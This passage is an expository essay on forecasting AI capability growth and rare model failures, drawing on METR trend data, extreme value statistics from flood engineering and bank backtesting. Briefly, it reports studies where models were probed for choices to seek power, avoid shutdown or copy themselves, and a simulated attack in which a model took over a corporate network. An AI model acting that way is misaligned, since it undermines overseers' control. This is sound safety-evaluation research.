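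A temporary speedup can look like a jump on a long enough chart. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it so quickly. But two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons about ten times longer. Even if growth then returned to the old rate, models would reach every later threshold about two years early. Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown by mid-2026.

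The same uncertainty applies to progress at Anthropic. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are added, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress. The lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and was partly catching up. It may be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Globaia also relays an argument that METR's data fit a one-time jump just as well as they fit a feedback loop in which each AI model speeds up the development of the next.

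Knowing the cause would help separate these possibilities. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos model, suggests that the model's jump could be temporary if Anthropic had used more training compute than its usual trend. The Indian Express reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall acceleration, and that it attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. But Anthropic withheld details of what was driving the speedup. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

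A more recent record shows how hard it is to interpret one model's score. Epoch AI's September trend predicted that the next record would be about 168 points if it came in mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Globaia reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If the trend had not changed, the chance of a score that high was only about one in 20.

However, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds models, so old scores change too. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, while Epoch AI's September data had 126 for the March 2023 version. If the scale has stretched by that much on both sides of GPT-5, which Epoch AI fixes at 150, Fable 5.2 would have scored about 170 on the September scale, well inside the interval. But Globaia may have used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 122 in September, in which case these scores show no stretching. Comparing all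 the old scores in both editions would show whether the scale has stretched.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tasks, scores stayed close to chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities really appeared this way, a developer could test one model, find no dangerous abilities, and then train a somewhat larger model that had them.

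Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring can create such jumps. Small gains compound, as they do in long agent tasks. If a model gets credit only when all 20 independent steps of a task are right, it succeeds about 1% of the time at 80% accuracy per step, 12% at 90% and 67% at 98%. Even if accuracy per step improves steadily, a chart of completed tasks shows almost no progress and then a jump.

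Later work supports a large part of this reply. Ruan and colleagues used far more models than earlier studies, which filled in the gaps between model sizes, and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth sigmoid curve. They could predict the rise using only models weaker than Llama-2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Other researchers had suggested that harsh scoring and too few data points could explain the apparent jumps.

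The smooth curves don't show that every ability is predictable, because they relate performance on a task to a model's general capability, which can itself jump when developers find a better training method. This seems to have happened with reasoning models.

A jump in the score can matter for safety even when the underlying skill grew smoothly, because some harms happen only if the model completes the whole task. In the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview completed an average of only six more of the 32 steps than Claude Opus 4.6, but it sometimes took over the whole network, which Opus 4.6 never did. The owner of a similar network would care more about the takeovers than about the average number of steps.

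Evaluators can use the average number of steps completed as an early warning while complete successes are still at zero. It won't give them a precise date, because a small error in forecasting accuracy per step becomes a large error in the forecast success rate. For example, if they forecast 96% accuracy per step on a 20-step task and the next model reaches 98%, the success rate will be 67% instead of the 44% they expected.

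### How long a faster trend takes to detect

Even a large change in growth rate is hard to see at first. Suppose that the doubling time falls from 207 days to 89, and that new models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling. After t days, the gap between the new trend and the old one, in doublings, is:

Gap = t/89 − t/207

A common rule is to wait until results are two standard deviations from the old trend, which here means one doubling. That takes about 156 days. By then, time horizons have grown by a factor of about 3.4, instead of the 1.7 predicted by the old trend.

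This delay can use up all of a developer's warning time. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours on the day growth speeds up, and the capability threshold is 40 hours. Models would take almost a year to reach the threshold on the old trend, but on the new trend they reach it after 155 days, a day before the gap reaches two standard deviations.

The delay is proportional to the scatter, so more precise tests would shorten it:

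| Scatter around the trend | Days until the gap is two standard deviations | Growth in time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of a doubling | 78 | 1.8 times |
| Half a doubling | 156 | 3.4 times |
| One doubling | 312 | 11 times |

Combining results from several models also provides evidence sooner. If a new frontier model came out every 30 days, the first four together would provide about as much evidence after 120 days as a single model does after 156 days. This assumes that the forecaster already suspects when growth changed.

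Ho and colleagues simulated the problem, and their method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months at a moderate noise level. That is faster than in the example above, mainly because their simulated models scattered by only roughly one month of progress in the setting they describe, compared with more than three months here. Noise mattered more than anything else they varied, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long.

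Their method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If growth really sped up in one year out of five and the method always detected it, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that only about 40% of alarms were correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate.

A developer could still act on such an alarm if the response took little effort, such as testing the next model earlier. Waiting for near certainty takes much longer. On real data, Ho and colleagues' method found a 1.95-fold speedup beginning in April 2024, just short of their twofold alarm threshold. They also note that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single break in their simulations, which would leave forecasters an even smaller gap to notice in the first months.

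METR's experience suggests that the delay in practice can be longer than 156 days. In its original study in March 2025, METR mentioned that time horizons might have been growing faster since 2024, but it had only six data points for that period, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Its larger update came in January 2026, almost two years after the faster trend seems to have begun.

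## Extreme value statistics for floods and for rare model behaviour

METR took almost two years to establish that growth had sped up, partly because each new frontier model adds only one point to the chart. Hydrologists collect data even more slowly, because a river has only one highest flood a year. Yet engineers in the Netherlands design dikes for a level that the water should exceed only once in 10,000 years on average. To estimate such a level from a few decades of measurements, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset. AI researchers have recently used the same theory to forecast, from a much smaller test, how badly a model will behave over a whole deployment.

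### Why maxima follow a small family of curves

Let F(x) be the probability that the water stays at or below level x on a given day. If the days are independent, the probability that it stays there on all n days is F(x)^n. For large n, the distribution of the highest level depends almost entirely on the upper tail of F, because the water is nearly certain to exceed any ordinary level at least once.

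Suppose that the chance of exceeding x on one day is e^(−x). The probability that the highest of n days is at most log n + z is then

(1 − e^(−z) / n)^n → exp(−e^(−z)) as n grows

The curve on the right is the Gumbel distribution. Its formula no longer contains n, so a longer period moves the curve to higher levels without changing its shape. Many other starting distributions, including the normal distribution, give the same curve after suitable rescaling.

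There are only two other possible shapes. The highest flood in ten years is the largest of ten yearly maxima. If one family of curves describes maxima over long periods, taking the largest of ten must therefore produce another curve in that family. Only three types of curve have this property. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if rescaled maxima settle into any fixed shape, it is one of these three. A single formula covers them all, the generalised extreme value distribution:

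G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ × (x − μ) / σ]^(−1/ξ))

G(x) is the probability that the year's maximum is at most x. The location μ sets where typical maxima lie, the scale σ sets how much they vary, and the shape ξ sets how fast the tail thins. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail with no upper limit, and a negative ξ implies an upper limit on flood size.

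The T-year return level is the level that the water has a 1/T chance of exceeding in any one year, and T is its return period. Setting G(x) to 1 − 1/T gives

Return level = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−log(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

The table shows return levels for a river with μ and σ both equal to one metre.

| Return period | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 5.6 m | 6.8 m | 8.5 m |
| 1,000 years | 7.9 m | 11.0 m | 15.9 m |
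| 10,000 years | 10.2 m | 16.1 m | 27.5 m |

Real records often can't distinguish between these columns. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) estimated ξ at 0.15 from 75 years of winter rainfall at Manjimup in Western Australia, with a standard error of 0.09, which is compatible with both 0 and 0.2. The theory limits the choice to one family of curves, but the data must still determine which curve applies, and the most extreme forecasts depend most on that choice.

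### Return periods when the risk is growing

If the risk stays the same and the years are independent, the return period is enough to calculate the risk over any number of years:

Risk over N years = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^N

A flood with a 1% annual chance therefore has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

When the risk changes, analysts can let the location depend on time:

μ = a + b × t

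They can also replace t with a covariate, a measured quantity that drives the change, such as sea level or the built-up share of a river basin. At Manjimup, where winters have been getting drier, Rootzén and Katz found that μ fell by about 0.17 mm a year.

Suppose that the annual chance of a flood starts at 1% and doubles every two years. It is 1.4% in the second year, 2% in the third and almost 23% in the tenth. The chance of at least one flood in the ten years is

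1 − 0.99 × 0.986 × 0.98 × … × 0.774 ≈ 55%

(If the chance doubled abruptly every two years instead of rising smoothly, the result would be 48%.) Someone who still treated this as a 100-year flood would expect a ten-year risk of 9.6%, less than a fifth of the actual risk.

An engineer could keep the return period by defining it as the average wait for the next flood, which in the example is just under ten years if the doubling continues. Rootzén and Katz object that this average is a poor guide to how likely a flood is in any particular period once the risk is changing, and that it depends on what happens after the structure has gone out of use.

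They propose to start from the period during which people will rely on the structure. The design life level is the level u that the water has a chosen probability p of exceeding at least once in that period:

1 − G₁(u) × G₂(u) × … × G_N(u) = p

Each year has its own G, so the trend enters the calculation directly. Their main example is an imaginary dike where μ and σ both start at one metre and grow by 2 millimetres a year, with ξ fixed at 0.1.

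| Years in use | Chance of a flood above the level | Design life level | Level if the first year's climate lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 11.5 m | 10.9 m |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 15.2 m | 14.4 m |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 12.6 m | 10.9 m |
| 2065–2114 | 1% | 16.6 m | 14.4 m |

A dike built in 2015 to the old standard of 10.9 metres would have about a 6.5% chance of flooding by 2064 instead of the intended 5%. Because the trend is slow, ignoring it does only modest harm. The average wait for a flood is far more sensitive to assumptions about the trend. For a level of 11.5 metres, the wait is 251 years if the trend continues forever and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the dike's risk during its 50 years of use is the same in both cases.

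The design life level doesn't show how the risk is spread over the period. Rootzén and Katz therefore suggest plotting the risk for each year, and they also define a second level that keeps the risk below a limit in every year. For the dike, a limit of 0.1% a year gives a second level of 12.0 metres.

The estimates are still uncertain. At Manjimup, the daily rainfall with a 5% chance of being exceeded between 2011 and 2060 was estimated at 121 mm, with a standard error of 36 mm. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 50 to 190 mm, which assumes the linear trend is correct.

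### The dispute over stationarity

A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time. Water engineers had long been trained to assume this, and they relied on it in practice. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that planning water infrastructure this way no longer fitted what scientists knew about climate change. The world was then spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on that infrastructure. Co-author Zbigniew Kundzewicz said in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *21st century water management* that the past had lost much of its value as a guide.

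According to the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges still assumed stationarity. Average sea level was the only exception.

Some of the resistance had good statistical reasons. Serinaldi and Kilsby replied to the attack in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), where they reworked three published flood analyses, of Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey, and added confidence intervals. A model with a trend has more quantities to estimate, and it assumes that the trend will hold for the structure's whole life. Serinaldi and Kilsby concluded that when analysts infer the trend from the flood record alone, without a well-understood mechanism, the extra uncertainty can leave the forecast with "no practical enhancement"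 in accuracy. A wrong trend can also produce physically inconsistent results. Without such a mechanism, they would keep the stationary model and widen its intervals because wet years tend to cluster.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, took a similar position. They had no doubt the climate was changing, and added that it always had. For them, the choice of model depends on whether the analyst knows how the causes of a change have developed. If records show how a town has spread across a river basin, the analyst should include that growth in the model, which reduces the uncertainty. Without such information, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would treat the basin's properties as random and use a stationary model.

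*Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that very long records are full of local trends that don't keep going in one direction. A trend in only 40 years of data may be part of a longer rise and fall.

Fitting a trend reduces a forecast's mean squared error only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of the fitted slope. Suppose an engineer wants to forecast the average yearly flood d years after the midpoint of the record. If the true slope is b, ignoring it causes an error of b × d. Fitting a slope removes this error but adds a typical error of SE × d, where SE is the fitted slope's standard error.

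With 30 years of data and a scatter of one metre between years, the standard error of the estimated slope is about 2 cm a year. A forecast for 50 years after the record ends is 65 years from the record's midpoint, so uncertainty in the slope alone would typically put it off by about 1.4 metres. If the true rise were 1 cm a year, ignoring it would cause an error of only 65 cm. So the sceptics are right that modelling a real trend can make a forecast worse.

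The case for keeping a stationary estimate is weaker when the trend is strong or its cause is known. Rootzén and Katz report that some researchers would rather keep that estimate and add a safety factor, but they think calculating the risk is clearly preferable when climate trends are likely to accelerate. They also accept much of the objection to projecting trends, because a straight line and a curve can look almost identical over the years of the record and then give very different projections. They know of no general rule for handling this, and recommend trying several trends, accepting less risk when the model is doubtful, and planning to revise the estimates.

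There is little doubt that AI forecasts should include a trend. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 implies a growth rate about ten times its standard error, so assuming no growth would be far worse than fitting a trend. Serinaldi and Kilsby's objection applies instead to the choice of trend, since the same chart supports doubling times from 89 to 196 days. Forecasters also lack much of the causal knowledge that Koutsoyiannis and Montanari ask for, because only the developers of most closed models know how much compute was used to train them.

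### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Extreme value theory is much easier to apply to a single language model than to a river, because the developer can send the model thousands of queries in a day, draw them all from the same source, and keep the model unchanged throughout. The difficulty is that a test may contain a thousand queries while users send billions a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. For each query, they define p as the probability that a randomly sampled answer shows a certain unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000, a test with one answer per query will probably record a refusal, but p is still 0.001. (Jones and colleagues call p the "elicitation probability", a different sense of the word from elicitation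 in capability tests.)

They convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. If one query in n scores above ψ, then

log(1/n) = a × ψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

The Gumbel distribution implies this for the tail. The second line is a return level, with queries in place of years. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the fitted line to the number of queries they expect in deployment, and convert the result back into a probability.

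As an illustration, suppose the line gives a highest p of one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Extending it gives these values:

| Number of queries | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 |

The logarithm of p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The last row contains a query that produces the behaviour about once in 15 tries, but a developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model was safe.

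Two theoretical arguments support a straight line, but neither is conclusive. Extreme value theory allows the Gumbel shape but also the two others, for which the line would bend. Jones and colleagues favor Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's average error on text it wasn't trained on falls in a regular way as developers train it with more compute. They suggest that later work could test which shape fits each case.

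### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries, treated a sample of 100 to 1,000 as the test, and forecast the results for a much larger set. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate the probability of a fixed sentence directly instead of sampling thousands of answers.

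They compared the tail fit with a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

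The third quantity is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n), which has the same form as the risk to a dike over its lifetime. It can be high even if every p is low.

The tail fit was more accurate in every comparison, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Much of that error comes from a minority of forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten, so the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 100 on average. The average error fell to about 1.3 orders of magnitude in larger tests, with 1,000 queries.

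For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it can falsely reassure a developer. The tail fit's forecasts were still too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

The forecasts were better in a more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of correct information. The average error in the highest p was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. When p stayed below 50% throughout the test but passed 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. However, this experiment had only 10,000 queries, and its probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred answers each, while the forecasts in the main experiment had to cover far smaller probabilities.

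Another experiment tested choices a model might make without a malicious user. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions like those companies use to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad choice were off by 0.05 on average with the tail fit and 0.12 with the normal curve. The errors were 0.14 and 0.18 when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act.

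In these experiments, the larger set was at most about a thousand times the size of the test. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but they could not check this, and their forecasts have no error bars.

### Kinds of query that the test never saw

The queries in the main experiment were also unusually uniform. They came from one generator with one set of instructions, and Jones and colleagues assumed that the deployment queries would come from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when a deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test happens to lack. They divide the forecast error into parts, which in simplified form are:

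Forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing kinds

The noise comes from fitting a line to only a few points, and with ten points it makes forecasts slightly too high on average. The curvature term appears when the tail isn't straight, and can make the forecast too high or too low. The last term can only make the forecast too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum give an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 99% chance of containing no such prompts, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. No statistical method can detect these prompts from the scores of the tested ones if the two kinds are largely unrelated.

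To see whether this matters in practice, they used real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, they fitted the line to 250 messages and checked it on another 2,050, only about eight times as many. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. All eleven models answered messages from the same dataset, so the results are weaker evidence than eleven separate failures would be. They still show that a method can work for a thousandfold extrapolation on generated queries and fail for an eightfold one on real messages.

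Schwarzer and Niekum reduce the forecast's error by changing the model, which hydrologists can't do with a river. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a large mock deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error. In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but simply training the agent to do better reduced it by about as much, a factor of 15. On the toxic messages, a gentler version reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets.

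A model can also become more predictable by failing more consistently. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks changes that would make forecasts more accurate by raising a risk score. Developers would also have to check that training had not just shifted the failures to cases the score doesn't cover. Schwarzer and Niekum looked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model in none.

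These experiments used problems that suit the method. Schwarzer and Niekum built the password game and the maze so that the rare, risky kind of task would usually be missing from the small test. The models they trained had at most eight billion parameters. Training also requires a large set of scored tasks like those in deployment, so it can't protect against a kind of query that nobody has thought of.

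### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The forecasts also need an accurate p for each test query, which is expensive when p is small. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will usually contain none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces the behaviour more often, and then correct for the alteration:

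Estimated p = average of h × (probability under the original / probability under the copy)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. In an idealised case, the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 answers from the original and once in ten from the copy. The copy's 500 answers then contain about 50 harmful ones. Each gets a weight of 0.001, and dividing their total weight by 500 gives the correct estimate of 0.0001.

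On small models that anyone can download, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could check this only where ordinary sampling was feasible, and they used 10,000 answers per query. The check therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates far below one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are as low as a few in a trillion. A second AI model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

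Their measurements show why a test with one answer per query can mislead. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply. With 10,000 sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Ordinary rewording could also change p by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to p for another.

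Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case on unseen queries. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, used a random 30% of these 7,725 queries as the test set, and predicted the highest p in the remaining 70%, the deployment set. The predictions were close, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The random split also put some rewordings of practically every question in the test set, so the deployment set contained no new kinds of question. The experiment supports the measurement of p but adds very little evidence about long extrapolations.

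### Threshold crossings as a theory of large losses

The three papers on rare behaviour all test their methods on data. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers only a mathematical model. An AI system has a control parameter α that varies at random, and a critical value α_c. Below the critical value the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the system jumps to a different state and causes a loss Y. Perrier's central claim is that, for large losses,

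P(Y > y) = P(α > α_c + η(y))

with an offset η(y) that shrinks to zero as y grows. If that is right, anyone who limits the chance of crossing the critical value also limits the chance of a catastrophe, and can concentrate on monitoring α.

Perrier's argument has a gap because the theorem assumes that η(y) falls to zero, but in the worked case it rises with y. In that case, the loss grows as α moves further past the critical value, so a larger loss requires a larger offset. The theorem would instead fit a system whose loss is greatest immediately after the crossing. The heavy tail that Perrier describes also depends on the distribution of α, and the worked case would not produce it if α were normally distributed.

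Nobody has identified α for a real system either. Perrier suggests it might represent computing resources or the strength of attacks on a model, but regards the question as open. The critical value also differs from a developer's capability threshold, which is a line people draw on a continuous scale. A model that moves slightly past that line does not suddenly behave differently. The paper is best read as a proposal for what to look for, and forecasters can't yet use it to calculate anything.

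### From one model to the next

The case for extrapolating from a small test to a larger deployment of the same model is reasonably good. The theory predicts a simple tail, the forecasts beat an obvious alternative, and developers can check them by running more queries. Developers should still expect errors of a factor of ten or more when the probabilities are tiny, and forecasts that are too low when users send new kinds of query. The experiments mostly measured whether a model gives a certain answer, so they don't establish that the same straight line holds for success on long tasks, which many rule-out tests measure.

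Forecasting the next model is a different problem, as a comparison with the flood data shows.

| | Rainfall at Manjimup | Queries to one model | Successive frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observation | The wettest day of a winter | A query's p | A new model's score |
| Number available | 75 | Hundreds or thousands | A few dozen |
| Speed of collection | One a year | Thousands a day | As companies release models |
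| What changes in between | The climate, slowly | Nothing, if the queries have one source | Training methods, compute and often the test |

Extreme value theory describes the largest of many comparable draws. The best model of a quarter is chosen from only a handful, and companies build each model partly on what they learned from previous ones. Splitting the period since early 2023 into quarters gives about 15 records. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations. With 15 observations instead of 75, the standard error of ξ would therefore rise from Manjimup's 0.09 to about 0.2. An estimate of 0.15 would then be compatible with both a hard ceiling on capability and a tail so heavy that its variance is infinite.

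Better data on the tail would not help much, because most of the change comes from the trend. At METR's rate since 2023, time horizons grow almost sevenfold in a year. In the flood formula, all of that growth appears as a change in μ, which extreme value theory does not predict. None of the papers on language models forecasts a later model's behaviour from an earlier one's. A developer that changes its model has to run the test queries again and fit a new line.

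The design life level is still useful for successive models because it does not depend on any particular distribution. Rootzén and Katz point out that analysts can calculate it with other methods. A developer could use it to state the probability that at least one model it releases during a given period will reach a threshold, instead of making an open-ended claim that its models are far below that threshold. Others could then check whether the claim held for that period.

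## Checking and correcting forecasts while the process changes

A developer that made such a claim for every period would create a record that others could score. Banks have kept such records since the 1990s, with a new forecast every trading day, and supervisors use them to decide how far to trust a bank's model. Machine learning, economics and software engineering have their own methods for testing and correcting forecasts of a changing process, but most of these methods need more results than AI forecasters have.

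### A bank's daily loss limit

A portfolio's value at risk is the loss it should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a bank reports a one-day, 1% value at risk of $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. Campbell (2005) explains in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* that regulators tie the capital a bank must hold to its value at risk, so a bank that reports too low a figure also holds too little capital.

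The upper end of a capability forecast is also a limit with a stated chance of being exceeded. Ajeya Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 40 hours, which means she gave a 20% chance that it would be longer.

When the bank's loss on a given day exceeds the limit, supervisors call it an exception. If the limit is accurate, exceptions occur at the stated rate, and earlier exceptions don't help predict the next one.

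Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of the rate. If there are x exceptions in T days, the observed rate is m = x/T. The test compares m with the promised rate α:

K = 2 × log[(m/α)^x × ((1 − m)/(1 − α))^(T − x)]

K is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. In a long record, an accurate limit produces a K above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a supervisor who accepts that rate of false alarms rejects the limit when K is above 3.84. With a 1% limit and 250 trading days, the expected number of exceptions is 2.5. Five exceptions give a K of 1.96, which is still compatible with an accurate limit, but seven give 5.50, and the supervisor would reject the limit.

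The test misses many bad limits. Campbell considers a bank whose losses exceed its limit on 3% of days, when they should do so on only 1%. With one year of data, the test detects the error in only 65% of cases. Two years of data raise this to about 90%, but the supervisor has to wait longer for an answer. In the meantime, the bank's capital charge is about 20% too small if its profits and losses follow a normal distribution.

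### Three zones instead of one cut-off

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, decided against a single cut-off because every cut-off is either low enough to reject too many accurate models or high enough to accept too many bad ones. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* instead divides the possible results for 250 days into three zones. The last two columns of the table give the probability of landing in each zone.

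| Zone | Exceptions | Capital multiplier | If the 1% limit is accurate | If losses exceed it on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

A result in the amber zone could come from a good model or a bad one. The supervisor should encourage the bank to provide more information before taking action, but the bank's capital multiplier rises anyway. With five exceptions, it rises about 13%, from 1.50 to 1.70. If profits and losses were normally distributed, that would be roughly enough to turn a limit that losses exceed 2% of the time into one that they exceed 1% of the time.

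Banks also change their portfolios while a limit applies, which can make a forecast look better or worse than it is. The Basel Committee therefore tests one-day limits, even though it also uses risk measures for longer periods. It requires banks to count exceptions using both their actual trading results and the results they would have had with the previous day's portfolio, and it uses the higher count to decide the zone.

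AI forecasters have a similar problem when a tester replaces its task suite between the forecast and the result. They could solve it the same way, by running the new model on both suites and counting a limit as broken if either score exceeds it. This would cost more, but it would prevent anyone from choosing the more convenient suite afterwards.

### What five forecasts can show

A bank gets 250 results a year. Suppose an AI forecaster publishes limits for five benchmarks, the best score on each should have a 20% chance of exceeding its limit, and the five results are independent.

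| Scores above their limits | If the true probability is 20% | If the true probability is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.1% |

Even with an accurate forecaster, three or more scores exceed their limits in 5.8% of cases. A test at the 5% level would therefore not reject a forecaster after three failures, even though most of its limits had failed. Rejection requires at least four, and a forecaster whose true failure rate is 50% would have that many in only 19% of cases.

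The Basel Committee has a rule for calculating the zones for other sample sizes. Adapted to five limits of this kind, the rule puts three or four failures in the amber zone and five in the red. Amber is a reasonable response to three failures, because a developer can ask for more evidence and prepare for faster progress without first proving the forecaster wrong.

Suppose a forecaster sets limits that should fail 20% of the time, but they actually fail 40% of the time. With 35 independent results, a test at the 5% significance level would have an 80% chance of detecting this. The registered AI forecasts scored so far cover only seven separate results, and those are not independent. If scores on all benchmarks always rose together, all five limits in the example would fail at once 20% of the time even for a well-calibrated forecaster, so five failures would be weak evidence against the forecaster.

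Forecasters could collect results faster by copying the one-day limit and publishing a limit for each frontier model shortly before its release. At one model a month, they would have 35 results in about three years. But a good record on forecasts made a month ahead would be weak evidence that forecasts made a year ahead are accurate.

### Exceptions that come in clusters

A limit can fail at the right rate overall and still be dangerous if the failures cluster. Campbell describes a framework for testing this that Christoffersen developed in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (1998). The supervisor compares how often a failure follows another failure with how often one follows an ordinary day. If the limit responds quickly enough to changes in the market, the two rates should be about the same.

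Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all in a row. Three of the four exceptions (75%) were followed by another, but only one of the 245 ordinary days with a next day in the record (0.4%) was followed by an exception. With only four exceptions, the bank would be in the green zone. But the clustering test gives a statistic of about 23, with the same cut-off of 3.84, so it clearly rejects the limit. Campbell points out that four large losses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread over a longer period, although only the eight could raise the bank's capital requirement.

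In AI forecasting, clusters of failed forecasts are probably more informative than the total number of failures, because a missed change in the trend causes several failures in a row, while a single unusual model usually causes only one.

Long forecasts make this harder to test. Suppose a forecaster sets a limit every month for the best time horizon 12 months later. If capability jumps unexpectedly, the next 12 results may all exceed their limits, because the forecaster set those limits before the jump. Those 12 failures in a row reflect one surprise, and even an excellent forecaster would have had them. To avoid this, the test needs forecasts whose periods don't overlap, which for one-year forecasts means one result a year.

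### Intervals that adjust after each miss

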